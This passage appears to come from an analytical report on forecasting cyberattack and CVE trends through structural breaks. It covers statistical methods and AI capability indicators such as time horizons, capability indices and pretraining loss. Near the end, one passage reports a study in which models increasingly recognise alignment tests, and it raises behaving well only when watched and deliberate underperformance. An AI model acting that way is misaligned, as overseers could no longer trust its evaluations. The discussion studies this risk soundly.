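Input data, such as the number of published CVEs, are available almost at once but are hard to interpret. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports that CVEs rose by 105% in a year, while additions to KEV rose by 37%. Microsoft's October update contained 1,415 security advisories, compared with about 100 a month before June, and attackers had already used one of the flaws. That count dates from the week of the release, so it leaves out anything attackers did with the patches afterwards. Anyone monitoring these inputs would have had a clear, early warning, but could not have used it to estimate how much attacks would increase. Garrity found that the number of newly exploited flaws per published CVE fell from 2.7% in late 2023 to 1.4% in the first half of 2026, so anyone assuming a fixed ratio would have predicted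 far too many exploited flaws.

Inputs can also stay the same through a break, as in the earlier example of attackers who start to write their own exploits. Outcomes show whether a break has happened, but they come late, and small changes can be detected only when there are many of them. The sensors behind EPSS detect attacks on about 12,000 CVEs a month. If these were independent, a 3% rise would stand out within a month, because it would add 360 CVEs and the standard deviation would be about 110. They are far from independent, but the EPSS developers can still detect much smaller changes than anyone who relies on KEV.

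The calibration test suggested earlier for version 5 gets more out of the same outcomes if the analyst runs it separately for each band of scores. With E for the sum of a band's predicted probabilities p, and O for the number of its flaws that attackers used, the statistic is

z = (O − E) / √(sum of p × (1 − p)).

In the example with 1,000 flaws, 900 had a score of 0.5%, so E was 4.5 for that band and 24.5 overall. If attackers began to use twice as many of the low-scored flaws, z would be only about 1 for all flaws together, which is unremarkable, but about 2.1 for the low band alone. A second month like that would leave little doubt that something had changed. An excess in every band would suggest that attackers were busier, while an excess only among low scores would suggest that they were choosing flaws differently. Tests of AI models' abilities may give earlier warning than any comparison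 with outcomes, though they measure ability rather than attacks.

### Why time-to-exploit can fall when nothing has changed

Time-to-exploit, the time from a flaw's publication to its first known exploitation, is a much-quoted indicator that seems to show an enormous break. According to CSO Online, the website Zero Day Clock put the average at 2.3 years for flaws from 2018, and projected one hour for 2026 and one minute by 2028.

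Part of such a fall is unavoidable. By May 2026, the data could include a flaw published that January only if attackers had exploited it within four months. Statisticians call this right truncation. In this invented example, attackers behave identically every year. Of 10,000 flaws published each 1 January, they use 40 on the first day, 20 after 6 months, 20 after 18 months and 20 after 42 months. An analyst computes the averages on 1 May 2026.

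| Published in | Known exploited | Average time-to-exploit | Share of these exploited on the first day | Share of all 10,000 exploited within 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 100 | 13.2 months | 40% | 0.4% |
| 2023 | 80 | 6 months | 50% | 0.4% |
| 2025 | 60 | 2 months | 67% | 0.4% |
| 2026 | 40 | 0 | 100% | 0.4% |

The average falls sharply and the share of first-day attacks rises sharply, although nothing underlying them has changed. The last column is correct because it covers each year's flaws over the same length of time and includes those that nobody has exploited.

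Zero Day Clock's *Independent Reproducibility Guide* shows that the site's yearly figures had this weakness in May 2026. They included only exploited flaws, grouped by the year in the CVE identifier, and were not corrected for newer flaws having been public for less time. The median was 771 days for 2018 and zero for 2026. But the 2026 figure came from 44 flaws that could not have been public for much more than four months, so a median of 771 days was impossible. The guide lists an audit that the figures passed, including a check that the prediction curve fitted them closely. Such an audit confirms the arithmetic, but the invented averages above would also suggest a rapid decline.

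The vendor StackHawk defends the trend on the grounds that the site's average leaves out the extremes at both ends. That protects against a few outliers but not against truncation, which removes all the slow exploits from recent years before anyone computes an average. Tom's Hardware concluded from the site's curve of how long flaws remain unexploited that no 2026 flaw lasted beyond six weeks, compared with about 24% of 2025 flaws. But a curve made only from exploited flaws has to reach zero by the age of the oldest flaw in the group, whatever attackers do.

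The older figures have the opposite problem. CISA's catalogue opened in November 2021, so a 2018 flaw dated only by its listing there appears to have gone unexploited for almost three years or more. The site's compilers partly corrected for this by using the dates of published exploit code. *Zero Day Clock – All The Pieces Matter* (2026), a post on jericho.blog, objects that this mixes two different events. The post's author, who works on a competing database, thinks the chart shows "more of a data skew than anything else", and notes that the site listed 320 zero-days for 2024 when his database listed 89. He concedes that he can't prove the skew without the raw data.

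Other sources show that the figure depends heavily on the definition. Information Security Buzz reports an average that fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023. The site's average for 2018 was 830 days, 13 times as long. *The vulnerability that gets you is eight months old* (Heaton, 2026) found a median of 242 days from publication to listing for 1,732 flaws in CISA's catalogue, while CrowdSec found that attackers had used 63% of 332 exploited flaws within a week. Heaton's figure includes CISA's delay in listing flaws, some of which were published before the catalogue opened. CrowdSec recorded attacks directly, over less than two years.

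Survival analysis, which medical researchers use for patients who are still alive when a study ends, accounts for flaws having been observed for different lengths of time. An unexploited flaw counts as "not exploited so far" and contributes information up to its present age. At each age when flaws are first exploited, the analyst divides the number newly exploited, d, by the number that reached that age unexploited, n. The estimated share still unexploited at a given age is the product of the factors (1 − d/n) up to that age.

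Of the 20,000 flaws from 2025 and 2026 in the table, attackers use 80 on the first day. At six months, only the 2025 flaws are old enough to count, and attackers use 20 of the remaining 9,960. The share still unexploited is (1 − 80/20,000) × (1 − 20/9,960) = 99.4%, so attackers use 0.6% within six months, which is correct. To look for a break, the analyst would compute a separate curve for each year and compare the curves only up to the age of the youngest group. The method cannot correct for label delay or a catalogue that started late, so she would also need sources that recorded attacks the same way throughout.

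Zero Day Clock has since moved toward fixed-window measures. By September 2026, the redesigned site was measuring how many flaws of each severity were attacked within 90 days of publication, per 10,000 published, using the same window for every year. It also compared unfinished years only with the same months of earlier years. VulnCheck's count of flaws attacked within 31 days of publication also uses a fixed window. That count was steady and shows no sign of the collapse that the yearly averages seemed to show, though it ends before the summer surge.

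## How can one forecast when the past may no longer apply?

An analyst who suspects a break still has to forecast next month's number. After a break, she can adapt by learning from her recent errors or giving more weight to recent data. Neither method helps with a future break, because the data don't yet reflect it.

### Why accurate models fail after a break

A forecast can go wrong because the model leaves out a variable, its coefficients are imprecise, the latest data contain mistakes, or the world has changed. In *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts*, Clements and Hendry (2010) distinguish errors that average out to zero, which make forecasts less precise, from errors that push every forecast in the same direction. They argue that the main cause of the second kind is a location shift, meaning a change in the average level of a series.

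Suppose the outcome equals 100 + 2 × (x − 10), plus some noise, where x averages 10 with a standard deviation of 3. If the 2 becomes a 3, someone who keeps using the old equation makes an extra error of x − 10, which averages zero and is usually no larger than 3. If the 100 becomes 130 instead, forecasts are 30 too low on average. The changed slope can still matter for decisions, as the Lucas critique implies. A government that used x to steer the outcome would underestimate the effect by a third, even though its forecasts looked almost as good as before.

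After a location shift, a naive forecast that repeats the latest value can beat a model that was exactly right before the shift. Many economic models pull their forecasts back towards a long-run average, which works well until the average changes. Suppose a series closes half the gap to its average each month, and the average jumps from 100 to 130. The model uses the correct rate of adjustment but still adjusts towards 100.

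| Month after the shift | Outcome | Model's forecast | Model's error | Naive forecast | Naive error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 115.0 | 100.0 | 15 | 100.0 | 15.0 |
| 2 | 122.5 | 107.5 | 15 | 115.0 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 126.3 | 111.3 | 15 | 122.5 | 3.8 |
| 4 | 128.1 | 113.1 | 15 | 126.3 | 1.9 |

The model makes the same error every month until somebody updates its average. The naive forecast improves because it uses the latest value, which came from the new process and so already includes the shift and the effects of any variables the forecaster doesn't know about. But in the first month, both forecasts are equally wrong. Clements and Hendry concede that such a rule doesn't really forecast, and that it "closely tracks outcomes after the event".

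### Adding the latest error

A forecaster can get much of the same benefit without giving up her model. Let f be the model's forecast for a month, s the size of the shift (zero if there was none), and n that month's noise, with variance σ². The outcome is f + s + n, so the model's error is s + n. If she adds this month's error to next month's forecast, the shift cancels:

next month's error = (s + next month's noise) − (s + this month's noise) = next month's noise − this month's noise.

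The remaining error averages zero, but it contains two months of noise, so its variance is 2σ². Without the correction, the average squared error would be s² + σ². The correction therefore reduces the average squared error when the shift is larger than the standard deviation of the noise. If there was no shift, it doubles the error variance, which makes the typical error about 41% larger.

Real CVE counts show a similar loss of accuracy. SOCRadar's *CVE trends September 2026* (2026) gives monthly counts for 2025, a fairly level year averaging about 4,000 new CVEs a month. A forecast of 4,000 for every month from February to December would have had a typical miss of 585 (the square root of the average squared miss). Adding the previous month's error to each forecast would have raised the typical miss to 893. Most of the increase came at the end of the year, when a low count of 3,021 in November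 led to a low forecast for December, but the December count was 5,495.

Averaging the last four errors reduces the variance from 2σ² to 1.25σ², but the correction then takes four months to reflect the full shift. Clements and Hendry (1996), in *Intercept Corrections and Structural Change*, tried both versions on a model of British wages, prices and unemployment. They fitted it to data up to 1979 and forecast 1980 to early 1993, when new economic policies may have changed how the three were related. The table gives the results for wages, in approximate percentages. A negative average means the forecasts were too high. The last column combines the other two.

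| Forecast horizon | Correction | Average error | Standard deviation of errors | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | None | −0.9 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| One quarter | Latest error | −0.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| One quarter | Average of last four | −0.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Three years | None | −8.9 | 3.7 | 9.6 |
| Three years | Latest error | −3.2 | 12.2 | 12.6 |
| Three years | Average of last four | −4.1 | 8.0 | 9.0 |

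Both corrections improved forecasts one quarter ahead. For forecasts three years ahead, correcting by the latest error removed most of the bias but added so much noise that the forecasts got worse overall, because the model carried one quarter's random error forward through twelve quarters.

### What the correction would have done in 2026

FIRST's monthly CVE forecasts for 2026 were too low from January on, so they are a good test. In this table, the corrected forecast is the original one plus the previous month's excess.

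| Month | Original forecast | Corrected forecast | Published | Original miss | Corrected miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | 3,320 | 4,265 | 4,420 | 1,100 | 155 |
| March | 3,651 | 4,751 | 5,930 | 2,279 | 1,179 |
| April | 3,564 | 5,843 | 5,660 | 2,096 | −183 |

The correction removes most of the miss in February and April but only about half of it in March. The miss that remains after correction is the change in the excess since the month before. Between February and March the excess grew from 1,100 to 2,279, and a forecaster could not have predicted that growth from February's error. In April the excess shrank slightly, so the corrected forecast was a little too high.

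SOCRadar's counts extend the test through the summer. They are up to 5% higher than the counts Gamblin used, so the April excess used for May's correction also comes from SOCRadar.

| Month | Published | Miss of original forecast | Miss of the forecast revised in May | Miss with last month's excess added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | 6,937 | 3,155 | 1,611 | 905 |
| June | 7,952 | 4,297 | 2,454 | 1,142 |
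| July | 9,761 | 5,940 | 4,000 | 1,643 |
| August | 10,536 | 6,786 | 5,037 | 846 |

The corrected forecasts are much better, but all four are too low. Clements and Hendry showed in 1996 that the correction removes the bias only if the trend stays the same, and here the trend had steepened. A forecaster could also add the latest change in the excess, assuming that the growth will continue. That would have reduced the misses for June and July to 237 and 501, but it would have overshot April by 1,624 and August by 797.

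The comparison with the May revision is not quite fair, because the corrected forecast for August uses July's count, which nobody had in May. The correction would have been no better than the revision for budgeting the rest of the year. In early May, adding April's excess of 2,096 to every remaining month would have given a total of 66,945 for 2026, about 2% above the 65,632 from Gamblin's refitted model. It would also have missed the summer surge.

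### How much old data to keep

When refitting a model after a break, discarding all the older data can make forecasts worse, as Pesaran and Timmermann (2006) show in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*. Old data bias the estimate towards the old regime but also make it less noisy, and the reduction in noise can matter more than the bias when there are few new data.

Pesaran and Pick (2010), in *Forecast Combination across Estimation Windows*, give a simple formula for a series that varies around a constant level. Suppose the level changed m months ago by λ standard deviations of the noise, and the forecaster averages the latest n months, where n is at least m. Her expected squared error, as a multiple of the noise variance, is

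1 + λ² × ((n − m) / n)² + 1/n.

The 1 is next month's noise, which no method can remove. The middle term is the bias from old data, and the last term is the error from estimating the level from only n observations. The table applies the formula four months after a break, with two years of data available.

| Data used | No break | Break of half a standard deviation | Break of three standard deviations |
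|---|---|---|---|
| Latest 4 months | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Latest 8 months | 1.13 | 1.19 | 3.38 |
| All 24 months | 1.04 | 1.22 | 7.29 |
| Average of these three forecasts | 1.09 | 1.14 | 2.87 |

After the small break, even forecasting from all 24 months is slightly better than using only the four new ones, but after the large break, including the old data makes the forecast much worse.

Both cases occurred in 2026. In SOCRadar's series, the average for March and April was 3.4 standard deviations above the 2025 average, so anyone forecasting CVE counts should have quickly stopped relying on the 2025 average. Rapid7's count of serious exploited flaws rose from 12.2 to 14.3 a month, which is only about 0.6 standard deviations if the counts follow a Poisson distribution. An analyst forecasting that series a few months after the change would have done better by keeping some of the older data.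 The same AI models may have contributed to both changes, so knowing that a capability jump has occurred is not enough to decide how much history to discard.

Pesaran and Timmermann find that keeping more old data helps when the break is small, when the data have become noisier since the break, and when the break is recent. But the forecaster has to estimate the size and date of the break, and estimates from a few months of data are poor. Averaging forecasts from several windows requires neither estimate. In the table, the average beats all three single windows after the small break and limits the error after the large one.

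For a series of 100 observations, Pesaran and Pick calculated how averaging forecasts over different estimation windows changes the expected squared error compared with using all the data. When there was no break, averaging raised the error by about 1% of the noise variance. When the level had shifted by one standard deviation, averaging lowered it by between 19% and 40%. They also tried the method on weekly returns of 20 stock-index futures. It had the smallest errors on average, though in many cases the differences were not statistically significant.

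A complex model needs old data for longer than a simple average does. Pesaran and Timmermann suggest using at least two or three observations for every coefficient. Their rule is for regressions and does not apply directly to the boosted trees in EPSS. But version 3 of EPSS had 1,477 inputs, many of which apply to only a few attacked flaws, so a model fitted to the first month after a jump would have very little evidence about most inputs.

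### Intervals that adapt

A forecaster can also adapt the width of her intervals. Conformal inference is a method for building intervals around any model's forecasts from that model's past errors. A 90% interval is made just wide enough that it would have covered 90% of those errors. This works if the data are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information, so the next error is equally likely to take any rank among the past ones. After a break, the next error is likely to be one of the largest.

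Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the interval after every outcome. Let α be the miss rate the forecaster wants, say 10%, and α_t the rate she uses to set the interval at time t. The rule is

α_(t+1) = α_t + γ × (α − miss_t),

where miss_t is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside. The step size γ controls how fast the interval adapts. With their choice of 0.005, a miss lowers α_t by 0.45 percentage points, which widens the next interval, and a hit raises it by 0.05 points. One miss therefore offsets nine hits, which keeps the long-run miss rate at one in ten.

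Gibbs and Candès proved that, however the data behave, the share of misses over T forecasts differs from α by at most

(max(α_1, 1 − α_1) + γ) / (γT).

If α and α_1 are both 10% and γ is 0.005, the bound is 181/T. It needs no assumption about the size, number or timing of breaks, but it is loose until there are many forecasts. After 1,000 forecasts, it guarantees only that the miss rate is below about 28%. Guaranteeing a rate within one percentage point of the target would take 18,100 forecasts, or almost 50 years of daily ones. Actual performance is usually much better than the bound. When Gibbs and Candès forecast the daily volatility of 12 stocks, the adaptive intervals did well for all of them, while fixed intervals failed badly for some, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis.

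However, they judged coverage by averages over 500 trading days. Twenty-five misses in a row lower such an average by only five percentage points, even though the forecasts would have failed their users every trading day for five weeks. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the guarantee as weaker than the usual one because it also applies only on average, over the whole stream of data. Users need coverage most in the month after a capability jump, but the guarantee does not ensure 90% coverage in that month.

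Forecast intervals for monthly indicators adapt especially slowly. If the intervals missed eight months in a row, a step size of 0.005 would lower α_t only from 10% to 6.4%, turning a 90% interval into a 93.6% one. The new errors would also join the past errors that set the width, which would help more. With a step size of 0.05, three misses in a row would push α_t below zero, and the interval would become infinitely wide. An infinite interval cannot miss, so it helps to meet the guarantee, but it gives the user no useful information.

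The rule also requires prompt feedback on whether each forecast missed, so delays in labeling make it harder to use for attacks than for CVE counts.

### Forecasting before an expected break

All these methods react to breaks. Pesaran and Timmermann explicitly assume no break in the period they forecast. Otherwise, they note, the forecaster would have to consider what new values the model's parameters might take.

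One way to do this is to make two forecasts, one for the case where the current regime continues and one for the case where it changes, and combine them. If p is the probability of a change, the chance of any outcome y is

P(y) = (1 − p) × P_continue(y) + p × P_change(y).

In early May 2026, a forecaster of CVE counts could use Gamblin's 65,632 as the first forecast. The second has to come from theory, analogy or expert judgment, because there is no data from the new regime yet. The model of attackers' costs and gains in an earlier section is an example of theory. For an analogy, the forecaster could look at an organisation that adopted the new tools early, such as Mozilla, which had been working with Anthropic. Mozilla published 176 CVEs in the first four months of 2026, up from 73 in the same period a year earlier. If every organisation's output rose by the same factor from May on, the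 2026 total would be about 98,000.

That forecast would have been far better than 65,632, but still too low, since the count had almost reached it by mid-November. However, good analogies are easy to choose in hindsight. Google's Chrome team had gone from 52 to 252 CVEs over the same months, and a forecast based on its growth would have been about 176,000. The forecast for a changed regime therefore needs its own wide range.

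Suppose the forecaster puts the probability of a change at 25%. She thinks the total has a 5% chance of exceeding 80,000 if the regime continues and an 85% chance if it changes. (These probabilities are invented.) The combined chance is

0.75 × 5% + 0.25 × 85% = 25%.

A company can pay $100,000 to reserve extra staff, who would save it $500,000 if the total exceeds 80,000. Reserving them is worthwhile if the chance of exceeding that total is above 20%. The company would decline if it considered only the first forecast, but would accept if it used the mixture. It doesn't need to know p exactly, only whether the chance of a change is above or below about 19%, where the decision switches.

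The probability-weighted average of the two forecasts, about 74,000, is much less useful because it is too high if the regime continues and far too low if it changes. FIRST's wide February interval had a related weakness, because readers could not tell how much of its upper half depended on a change of regime.

Separate forecasts also make it easier to learn from new data. Suppose that a count as high as May's 6,937 had a 10% chance if the regime continued and a 50% chance if it had changed. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a change rises from 25% to

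(0.25 × 0.50) / (0.25 × 0.50 + 0.75 × 0.10) = 62.5%.

The forecaster can therefore move most of the way to the second forecast after a single month, without building a new model in the middle of a crisis. This works only if she wrote down both forecasts beforehand. Otherwise she will be tempted to adjust the second one to fit what has just happened.

The method's weakness is that p is hard to check. As with FIRST's yearly interval, one outcome is not enough to judge it. An evaluator would need about 40 forecasts of 25%, or ten years' worth at one a quarter, to tell whether breaks really come 25% of the time or only 10%. Forecasting many series at once would produce results sooner, but a single new AI model could change several of them together, so 40 forecasts made in the same quarter would provide much less evidence than 40 spread over ten years. The forecast for a changed regime is even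 harder to evaluate, because it can be tested only when a change happens.

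## Can measures of AI capability warn before harm appears?

A forecaster estimating the probability of a change of regime needs a leading indicator, a measure that changes before harm appears. Records of attacks arrive too late. Results from tests of AI models are available sooner, and in 2026 they did change first. By February, the AI Security Institute's estimates implied that the length of cyber tasks that models can complete was growing almost sixfold a year, up from less than threefold three months earlier. Mythos Preview followed in April, software fixes surged in July, and Google's count of exploited zero-days jumped in August. Someone who acted on the April results would have had three or four months to prepare.

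But the results gave little idea of how much harm to prepare for. The number of working Firefox exploits rose about ninetyfold between two of Anthropic's models, while Google's monthly count of exploited flaws rose by two-thirds.

### How the main measures work

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes the most widely quoted measure. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it times skilled professionals on most of its hundred or more tasks, which mainly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each AI model then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. One way to write such a curve is

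chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b),

where t is the time a human expert needs and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The value h is the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If h is two hours and b is 1, the model has an 80% chance on a half-hour task and a 20% chance on an eight-hour one.

The trend in these horizons is more reliable than their level. When *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons themselves by 28 to 47%. Correcting for noise in the task lengths might instead lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, though METR (2026) could not rule out any reduction from 0 to 60%. According to *On the estimation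 and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold steps. Models crossing the easier stretch would therefore seem to speed up.

By May 2026, METR's tasks were too easy for the best models. When METR added Mythos Preview, it warned that any time horizon above 16 hours was unreliable. In November it added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports continued exponential progress in some abilities but weaker results on tasks that need judgment. For instance, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. These weaker results offer little reassurance about security, because progress has been fastest where a computer can check the answer,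 and a computer can check whether an exploit works.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks, so it can remain useful longer than any one of them. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes how the index uses item response theory, a technique for scoring exams, to assign each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty. A model's expected result on a benchmark depends on the gap between the two, so a model can get a score without being run on every benchmark. Anthropic computes its own version, AECI, and uses it in evaluations under its safety policy.

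The index itself had a structural break in April 2024, when Epoch AI found that the best score began to rise almost twice as fast. This was around the time that developers started to build reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in four measures and found it in three. The exception was an index based on a test called WeirdML V2, which gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, argues that the break in the best score was a break in the scores of OpenAI's models. The scores of Anthropic's models began to rise faster by a similar factor only in late 2025, when they were catching up with the leaders. If so, tracking only the best score partly measures which company is in front.

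The newest public measure is pretraining loss. Language models first learn by predicting the next token, or piece of text, in a huge collection of writing. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better, and a model that always gave the right token 50% would have a loss of 0.69. (Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so "log-perplexity" is another name for loss.)

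### A sevenfold acceleration

OpenAI kept its models' losses secret until 22 November 2026, when its chief scientist published them. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that developers should use this measure to compare models and to inform shared safety standards. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these are losses per token in natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the right token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the mathematics model.

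Two days later, METR published its analysis in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). OpenAI had measured the loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of its own code that it kept out of their training. METR fitted a line with one bend, leaving OpenAI's unreleased internal model out of the fit. The loss fell by 0.022 a year before February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, the loss falls about as much in nine months as it did in five years at the old rate.

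The steep part of the line rests on only a few models, and the flat part does not show steady progress, since the loss dropped by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and then barely moved for years. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) proposes that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the average over the whole period is more informative than the slope since February. Between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and late 2026, the loss fell by 0.15 to 0.76, or about 0.04 a year, which is roughly twice the old rate rather than seven times. The explanation fits what is publicly known, but gw does not claim to have proved it. Even if OpenAI was catching up, it still has a much more capable model than it had a year earlier.

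Measurement problems may account for some of the bend. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI admits its test sample is small, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new one cuts the same text into 10% fewer tokens, each token carries more information, and the loss per token rises by 11% even when the model predicts the text as well as before. Without a correction, such a change would hide progress around 2024 and make the old line look too flat. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog, thinks an artefact is possible but unlikely.

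Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports on a METR note about why OpenAI's loss breaks its trend while ECI and a similar index called MCI do not. METR's researchers hypothesize that models differ in how well they use longer outputs. Someone watching for a capability jump would have seen a sign of one in the loss but not in the two indices.

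The choice of slope matters a lot for planning. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities once the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. A model would go from 0.76 to 0.70 in about five months at the new rate and in almost three years at the old one. But even a perfect forecast of the loss would not reveal what those abilities will be. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

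### From capability to harm

An analyst who wants to forecast harm from a test result has to estimate who can use the AI model, what they will do with it, and how defenders will respond. In 2025, SaferAI, a French nonprofit, published nine quantitative models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. They combine the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage when it does. They also divide each attack into steps, to account for AI helping with some steps more than others.

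In an invented example with that structure, a hundred groups each make ten attempts a year, and a successful attack does $1 million of damage. To succeed, a group has to find a promising target (30%), write a working exploit (20%), spread through the network (50%), and get data out before anyone stops the attack (50%). Multiplying these gives a 1.5% chance per attempt, so the expected damage is $15 million a year. A new AI model then raises the chance of writing a working exploit from 20% to 80%.

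| Situation | Success per attempt | Expected damage a year |
|---|---|---|
| Before the new model | 1.5% | $15 million |
| All groups use it | 6.0% | $60 million |
| A quarter of the groups use it | 2.6% | $26 million |
| A quarter use it, and defenders halve the chance of getting data out | 1.3% | $13 million |

The test result is the same in the last three rows, but the damage ranges from four times the old level to slightly below it. If the model also let every group make five times as many attempts, the damage in the last row would rise to $66 million, and a test of exploit writing would not detect this increase.

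Past incidents can supply the starting values for such a model, though the attack data has the gaps described in earlier sections. They can't show how much a higher benchmark score raises each factor. SaferAI therefore had human experts, and language models standing in for experts, estimate the factors from scores on two cyber benchmarks. It then simulated many combinations of their estimates. The resulting range reflects the experts' uncertainty, but it would be too narrow if they all made the same mistake. The estimates are also based on the attackers the experts knew, so the Lucas critique applies if cheaper attacks bring in a different kind of attacker.

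Access may change most abruptly. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, but Epoch AI's article on Mythos reported that GPT-5.5 had similar cyber abilities. One company's restrictions protect others only until a rival catches up and offers wider access. Once a model with similar abilities has open weights, anybody can download it, and no company can monitor its use or withdraw it. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged the best ones by an average of about three months on its index, though the lag for writing exploits could be longer or shorter. The agents in the PaperCut campaign ran on an open-weight model, so it is probably a more urgent warning when an open-weight model passes a cyber test than when a restricted one does.

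Benchmarks may also overstate what models do in practice. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons projected from ECI with figures that OpenAI and Google reported from their own research work. At 80% reliability, the projections were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This gap is a strong reason not to treat a time horizon as a forecast of useful work, but a weaker reason to discount the risk of attacks, because an attacker often needs much less reliability than a research team. An attacker with a 5% chance of breaking into each of 100 independent targets has a 99.4% chance of breaking into at least one.

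### When the tests themselves mislead

A benchmark stops registering progress once models can answer nearly everything on it. Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a test of general knowledge on which GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 86.4% in 2023, and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93%. Someone using MMLU as a warning would have seen progress nearly stop in the years when ECI was speeding up. A model that links harm to a benchmark score fails at the same point, because a good attacker and a much better one would get nearly the same score.

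Test results also depend on how much the tester spends. Suppose an AI model has a 1% chance of producing a working exploit in a run that costs $10. A tester who spends $10 will almost certainly report a failure, while one who spends $1,000 on 100 independent runs has a 63% chance of at least one success. An attacker can try each exploit and keep one that works, so the larger budget is the relevant one. METR's *Notes* include a July 2026 survey of ways to measure ability as spending changes. Without such a method, a series of results can jump because testers spent more, or fail to show a jump in ability because they didn't.

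The same notes describe a November study in which AI agents examined 19 tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because an environment looked fake. This undermines alignment tests the most, since a model could behave well only when it recognises that it is being tested. A model could also deliberately do badly on a capability test, but being able to recognise tests is not evidence that models do this.

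Finally, the public sees only some of the models. METR's time horizons cover public models, and its page listed Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among the recent ones it had not measured. 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Anthropic had three unreleased models, from August, September and November, and that the last was clearly ahead of anything it had released. Giving an outside evaluator access to a company does not always solve this problem. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which assessed how much AI was speeding up research at the company, discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative before publication.

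Outside attackers can't use an unreleased model unless they steal it, so regular measurements of internal models would give defenders an earlier warning than measurements at release. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies also publish how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the AI's actions, and how the company divides its computing power. These figures may change before capability does, but they are less directly related to harm.

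### Loss as a speed limit

Pachocki also proposed that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only once they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for agreed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and suggested perplexity as the measure. A developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

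Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published the losses of Anthropic's own models and offered to work on shared measures, but objected to basing a limit on loss. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives Kaplan's figures for several OpenAI models.

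| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index (AECI) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly the same loss as one another, although their index rose from 130 to 140.

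Kaplan also thinks a developer can easily game the measured loss by changing the training setup or the format of the test. For example, it could leave some material out of pretraining and teach it to the model afterwards, which would raise the loss without making the finished product weaker. Even if every company is honest, only the slopes can be compared between companies, because each measures loss on its own code.

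The remaining objection is that a limit on loss would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers potentially more dangerous. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that developers could also use the waiting time to find better training methods. Besides raising the familiar problem of Goodhart's law, this objection is close to Lucas's original argument. Loss has been a useful guide to capability while developers have been free to lower it, but a limit would change how they choose to improve their models.

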